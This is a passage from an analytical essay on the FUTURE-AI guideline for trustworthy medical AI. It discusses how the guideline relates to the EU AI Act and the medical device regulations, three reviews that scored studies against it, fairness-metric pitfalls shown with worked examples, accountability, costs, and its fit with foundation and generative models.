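Following FUTURE-AI does not prove that a company complies with the Act. Companies can show compliance more easily by following harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Once the Commission has listed such a standard in the EU's Official Journal, authorities must presume that a system conforming to it meets the requirements the standard covers. FUTURE-AI is not a harmonised standard. Neither is the IEEE standard for medical AI that Lekadir and colleagues give as an example under Universality 2, because the IEEE, an international engineering association, is not a European standards body.

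The delay in writing these standards was a main reason for postponing the high-risk rules. The European Parliament and Council have now told the Commission to request standards that would help companies comply with the AI Act and product laws, including the device regulations, together. FUTURE-AI could be a useful source for the medical standards, particularly on local validation. It would need much more work first, because it deliberately leaves methods and most thresholds to developers, and a notified body needs specific requirements to check.

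Lekadir and colleagues acknowledge that "future work is needed to incorporate these recommendations into regulatory procedures". They propose mechanisms such as logging, but concede that liability remains unresolved.

### Changes after release

Lekadir and colleagues complain that "current regulations prevent post release modifications", such as the recalibration they recommend, because a change would void the manufacturer's original validation. They want future rules to allow local adaptations within limits set in advance.

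The AI Act already did much of this when the BMJ paper appeared. Article 43(4) requires a new conformity assessment only after a substantial modification. If a system continues to learn after its release, changes that the provider determined at the first assessment and described in the technical documentation do not count as substantial. The Act's general definition of a substantial modification also excludes changes that the provider planned in that assessment.

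Suppose the maker of the breast MRI tool plans to recalibrate it at each new hospital. The maker could describe the method in its technical file, including the number of local scans it will use and the lowest detection rate it will accept. Recalibration within those limits would not require a new assessment under the AI Act. If a hospital substantially modified the tool, the hospital would become the provider and take on the provider's duties.

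The complaint is stronger under the device regulations, where a manufacturer generally needs its notified body's approval for changes to an assessed device that could affect safety or performance. Retraining a diagnostic model could easily be such a change. Even there, "prevent" is too strong, because the regulations allow these changes with approval.

The Act's transitional rules give companies a reason to leave older tools unchanged, even when the periodic audits recommended in FUTURE-AI's Traceability 4 show that a major update is needed. If a company lawfully sells the first unit of a tool before 2 August 2028, it can keep selling that tool without meeting the high-risk requirements, as long as it does not significantly change the design. The only exception is tools meant for public authorities, which must comply by August 2030 regardless.

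## Who has used FUTURE-AI, and is it too hard to apply?

No law requires anyone to follow FUTURE-AI, so its influence depends on who chooses to use it. Researchers may cite it in passing, reviewers may score published studies against it, and developers or hospitals may follow it when they build or buy a tool. Patients benefit only if it changes what developers build or hospitals buy, and those changes are the hardest to observe.

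### Citation and adoption

Paperguide, a search site for research papers, lists 74 citations for Lekadir and colleagues' paper but does not date the count. The listing names the BMJ as the journal but gives the preprint's year (2023) and second author (Aasa Feragen). The total therefore probably includes citations of the preprint, and it is a poor guide to the attention the paper has had since February 2025.

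Even an exact citation count would show little about use. Elnaeem's article on imaging reports, for instance, lists FUTURE-AI among the overarching frameworks, which an author can do without applying any of its recommendations.

The FAIR principles, which Lekadir took as his model, have a stronger standing, since applicants for one EU funding call had to comply with them. FUTURE-AI would have a similar standing if a funder, regulator or hospital group required it, or if manufacturers published their completed self-assessments. Journal articles rarely record such decisions, but they do show FUTURE-AI being used to assess other people's studies.

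### Three reviews that scored studies against it

*AI in radiological imaging of soft-tissue and bone tumours* (Spaanderman, Marzetti and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 325 papers on AI that diagnoses these tumours from scans or predicts their course. It turned FUTURE-AI's 30 recommendations into a checklist and gave each paper 0, 0.5 or 1 point per item. The average score was 5.1 out of 30 (17%). The best paper scored 11.5, and five items scored 0 in every paper.

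They also scored the papers against CLAIM, the Checklist for Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging, a reporting guideline endorsed by the Radiological Society of North America. They split some of its 44 items, making 53 in total, and the papers averaged 28.9, or 55%. It is unsurprising that the papers scored higher on a reporting guideline than on FUTURE-AI, since much of the work FUTURE-AI recommends may never appear in a paper.

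Fairness had the highest adherence rate of the six principles, at 37%, and traceability the lowest, at 1%. The missing logs and audits are not a serious failing, because nearly all of the papers describe prototypes and FUTURE-AI gives five of its six traceability recommendations only the lower grade for research tools. But this does not fully explain the low adherence, since the papers averaged 2.9 points, or 24%, on 12 items that FUTURE-AI strongly recommends even for research tools.

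These scores show a gap between the guideline and earlier research rather than a refusal to comply. All of the papers came out between 2008 and mid-July 2024, more than six months before the BMJ version. Spaanderman and colleagues expected low scores because the guideline was new and demanding. Two members of the group, Stefan Klein and Martijn Starmans, also co-wrote FUTURE-AI, and some of the group's funding came from EuCanImage, one of the five projects behind the guideline. The group is therefore hardly neutral on whether the field needs it. But some of the weaknesses they found matter whatever one thinks of FUTURE-AI. For example, only 22% of the papers included external testing.

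The results look much better in pharmacovigilance, the monitoring of medicines for side effects. In *Applying AI to Structured Real-World Data for Pharmacovigilance Purposes*, Dimitsaki, Natsiavas and Jaulent (2024) reviewed 36 studies that applied AI to sources such as health records. They scored the studies on only the 12 recommendations with the higher grade for research tools in the preprint. Scores ranged from 42% to 75%, and 32 of the 36 studies scored at least 50%. The average works out at about 60%, compared with 24% in the tumour review on what appear to be the same 12 items.

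The scoring rules probably account for much of the difference, though drug safety researchers may also be more careful. Every score in the pharmacovigilance review is a whole number of twelfths, so the reviewers evidently gave no half points. They also loosened some of the items. In the guideline, Explainability 1 is about asking users whether a tool needs explanations, but Dimitsaki and colleagues described it as the use of interpretable or explainable models. A team could satisfy that version with a simple statistical model and without speaking to any doctors. The guideline's Robustness 3 centres on testing the tool under realistic variations, whereas their version mentions regularisation, a routine technique for stopping a model from fitting its training data too closely.

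The third review, *Vision Foundation Models in Radiology* (Vergara-Richart, Rafael-Palou and colleagues, 2026), covered 67 papers on foundation models, which learn general features from large image collections so that developers can adapt them to many tasks. The reviewers all work for Quibim, a Spanish medical imaging company, so the guideline has at least some readers in industry, though here they applied it to published research rather than to their own product. The review used the most lenient rule, counting a principle as "reported" if a paper described at least one relevant element. Under this rule, 94% of the papers reported robustness, 80.5% traceability and 50.7% fairness, and 29.9% reported all six principles.

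A paper that describes its model carefully and does nothing else under traceability would get full credit from Vergara-Richart and colleagues, but at most one point out of six (17%) in the tumour review. The tumour reviewers must also have been strict about what counts as documentation, because the papers they reviewed averaged only 0.1 points for all of traceability, even though any published paper documents its model to some degree.

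| Review | Studies | What the reviewers scored | How a study earned credit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spaanderman and colleagues | 325 on tumour imaging, 2008 to 2024 | 30 recommendations | 0, 0.5 or 1 point for each | Average of 17% |
| Dimitsaki and colleagues | 36 on drug safety, 2015 to 2023 | 12 recommendations | Apparently all or nothing for each | Average of about 60% |
| Vergara-Richart and colleagues | 67 on radiology foundation models, to March 2026 | Six principles | One relevant element for each | 29.9% reported all six |

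Comparing these figures does not show that adherence is rising. Vergara-Richart and colleagues overstate their result when they write that 20 papers "comprehensively addressed all principles", because they did not assess completeness. Of the 63 papers they credited with robustness, only four reported testing across different scanners, which is one of the first things a hospital would want to know about the hypothetical breast MRI tool.

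None of the three reviews set out to record whether the teams had read FUTURE-AI, so a high score could come from ordinary good practice. Many trials likewise met most of CONSORT-AI without citing it.

### How much the wording leaves open

One objection to FUTURE-AI is that a guideline 117 experts can agree on is too general to apply. The consensus process partly supports this objection, because the organisers discarded the drafts that drew the most criticism, and most of those named specific methods. The specifics remain in the tables of examples, and each team has to judge whether an example suits its case.

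Fairness 3 shows what can go wrong. Its sample range for the statistical parity difference allows the shares of patients that a tool flags in two groups to differ by at most ten percentage points. Suppose a disease is more common in women than in men, and a tool correctly flags 90% of ill patients and wrongly flags 10% of healthy ones in both groups.

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 1,000 | 1,000 |
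| Ill | 250 | 100 |
| Ill and flagged | 225 | 90 |
| Healthy but flagged | 75 | 90 |
| All flagged | 300 (30%) | 180 (18%) |

The difference is 0.12, so the tool fails, although it makes errors at the same rate in both groups. When the error rates are equal, the difference in the share of people flagged is the gap between the share of ill patients caught and the share of healthy patients wrongly flagged, multiplied by the difference in how common the disease is: (0.9 − 0.1) × (0.25 − 0.10) = 0.12. A perfect tool would also fail, with a larger difference of 0.15, while a tool that flagged people at random would pass.

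The developers could bring the tool within the range by making it flag 20 more healthy men or miss 20 more ill women, but neither change would make it more accurate or help anyone.

The same criterion can also pass a tool that treats one group worse. One example is the breast MRI tool that finds 90% of cancers in most women but only 75% in women with dense breasts. If 100 in every 1,000 women in each group have cancer, and the tool wrongly flags 10% of the rest, it flags 16.5% of women with dense breasts and 18% of the others. The difference is only 0.015, but the tool misses 25 cancers per 1,000 women with dense breasts and 10 per 1,000 of the others.

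Lekadir and colleagues could fairly point out that the range is only an example, and that they also list equalised odds, which compares error rates and would give the sensible verdict in both cases. Under General 4, developers should also consider the flaws of metrics when choosing them. A statistician would probably do so, but a small team without one is more likely to copy the example, and such teams most need step-by-step guidance. So two teams with identical tools could follow Fairness 3 and reach opposite conclusions.

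The authors say they kept the wording general on purpose, because the right technique varies with the use and standards may change. This is a good argument where methods change quickly. The first papers that qualified for the foundation model review appeared in late 2023, after the consortium's last meetings, so a list of approved techniques from that summer would already look dated. The argument is weaker for fairness measures, because the conflict between statistical parity and equal error rates is mathematical and will not change. The guideline could have said in a sentence when each measure is suitable without requiring a particular technique.

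Spaanderman's team also produced some evidence on how much readers disagree about what the recommendations mean. Three reviewers independently scored the same papers, and the team measured their agreement with Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. For FUTURE-AI, kappa rose from 0.68 to 0.92 after the reviewers discussed their differences and scored the same papers again several weeks later. For CLAIM, it rose from 0.58 to 0.80.

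So the guideline is not hopelessly vague, and it was no harder to score consistently than an established reporting checklist. Some of the agreement was probably easy, since it takes little judgement to see that a paper doesn't mention audits. Agreement also rose to 0.92 because three colleagues settled on shared rules for papers they had already read. Another group could agree among themselves just as well using different rules, which is roughly what happened across the three reviews.

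### Who answers for a mistake

A second objection is about accountability. *Accountability Framework for Healthcare AI Systems* (2025) attributes part of the difficulty to the limited transparency of complex models, which makes it less clear who should answer for a decision influenced by an AI tool. FUTURE-AI addresses this in Traceability 6, under which the parties should assign roles and responsibility for errors and set up compensation and support for patients harmed by them.

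This is more concrete than a general appeal to accountability, but it leaves the parties to divide responsibility among themselves, and they may not have equal bargaining power. A manufacturer could write a contract that makes the clinician responsible for every result she accepts. Such a contract would define responsibilities clearly, as Traceability 6 recommends, but would arguably assign them to the wrong party.

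Toro-Tobon and colleagues argue in *Clinician in the loop* (BMJ, 2026) that something like this is already happening. In their example, an endocrinologist examines a thyroid nodule on ultrasound and judges it to be a harmless cyst, but an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious. If she accepts the AI's result, the patient may go through unnecessary and possibly harmful care. If she overrides it, she has to document and justify not doing a biopsy, and the patient may come to harm if the tool was right. In their view, keeping a clinician in the loop shifts responsibility for safety from developers to doctors and is not a reliable failsafe.

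They criticize a common practice, not FUTURE-AI itself, but their criticism applies to Usability 2, which relies on people to notice errors and overrule the tool. FUTURE-AI offers some protection through Usability 4, which includes tests for automation bias, and Explainability 2, which includes checks on whether explanations make users overconfident. A hospital that ran these tests would at least learn how often its doctors catch the tool's mistakes. However, Explainability 2 has only the lower grade, even for deployable tools.

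Lekadir and colleagues concede they have not settled who should carry out audits or who should be accountable for errors. An international guideline could hardly settle liability, which depends on national law, and in the EU the AI Act already assigns many duties to providers and deployers. FUTURE-AI could still have proposed a default, for example that the manufacturer is accountable for errors in the model unless the hospital has used it outside its stated purpose.

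### What it costs

The FUTURE-AI guideline acknowledges that following it may be expensive for developers and health systems. It warns that this could widen existing disparities, because small developers and poorer health systems would find it hardest to pay. It suggests that organisations from different sectors share the cost, but doesn't say how.

They mainly reply that starting early may save money. A team that defines the clinical need at the outset is less likely to build something nobody wants, and one that plans for logging or oversight avoids rebuilding the software later. This is plausible, but they give no figures, and it applies mainly to design costs. Other costs recur however early a team starts. If the maker of the breast MRI tool sells it to 20 hospitals, Universality 4 implies 20 local validations, and auditing each site yearly would mean 100 audits in five years. Someone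 must also train new staff and keep the logs secure.

Legal scholars at Harvard and Boston University have raised the same problem with similar guidance from the Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI. OR Manager (2025), a trade publication for operating room managers, reported on their article in the medical journal JAMA. The guidance recommends a governance committee, validation on local patients and continuous monitoring, all of which have close equivalents in FUTURE-AI. The scholars welcomed it but thought it might be "aspirational" for many hospitals, since a large academic centre is more likely to have the capacity for rigorous validation than a small community hospital. If this is a problem in the United States, it is likely to be a greater one in the low-resource settings that FUTURE-AI is also meant to serve.

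The consortium considered cost when it dropped third-party clinical evaluation as impractical. It could also have marked which recommendations a hospital with little money should follow first. The two existing grades depend on how close a tool is to patients and don't account for what its users can afford.

Yet cost cannot explain all of the low scores in the tumour review. Writing down the intended clinical setting, or listing possible sources of bias before training starts, takes a few meetings. Spaanderman and colleagues found that most papers had not comprehensively identified sources of bias early on, and only 13.8% met the CLAIM item on stating a hypothesis in advance. A poor team could do these things right away, and should probably start with them.

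### A living guideline and generative AI

A revision could fix some of these problems, and the FUTURE-AI consortium calls the guideline a living framework. It plans webinars and workshops with researchers, manufacturers, users and regulators. But the BMJ paper sets no date for a revision and doesn't say how one would be decided on or who would approve the changes.

Foundation models are a good reason to revise FUTURE-AI. Under Usability 1 and Universality 1, developers define what a tool is for and where clinicians will use it, and much of the later work depends on the answers. The studies in Vergara-Richart and colleagues' review tested their models on a median of six tasks, and one study used 146. The team that trains such a model cannot describe the clinical setting for uses that others have not thought of yet. A team that later adapts the model for breast MRI can describe the setting,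 but it did not choose the original training data and may not be able to find out which patients those data represent. FUTURE-AI makes the whole development team jointly responsible, which works less well when one organisation trains the model and another adapts it without any contact between them.

Some of FUTURE-AI's recommendations are also hard to apply to tools that write text. Traceability 3 recommends checks for implausible outputs, which would catch a tumour measured at three metres, but an invented finding in a radiology report can be plausible. It also recommends calibrated uncertainty estimates, which are easier to interpret for a single diagnosis than for a page of prose. A team cannot apply the sample fairness range directly to a written summary, because the range compares how many patients a tool flags in each group, and a summary may flag no one. The developers would first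 have to decide what counts as an error in the text, such as leaving out a symptom, and then compare how often it happens in each group.
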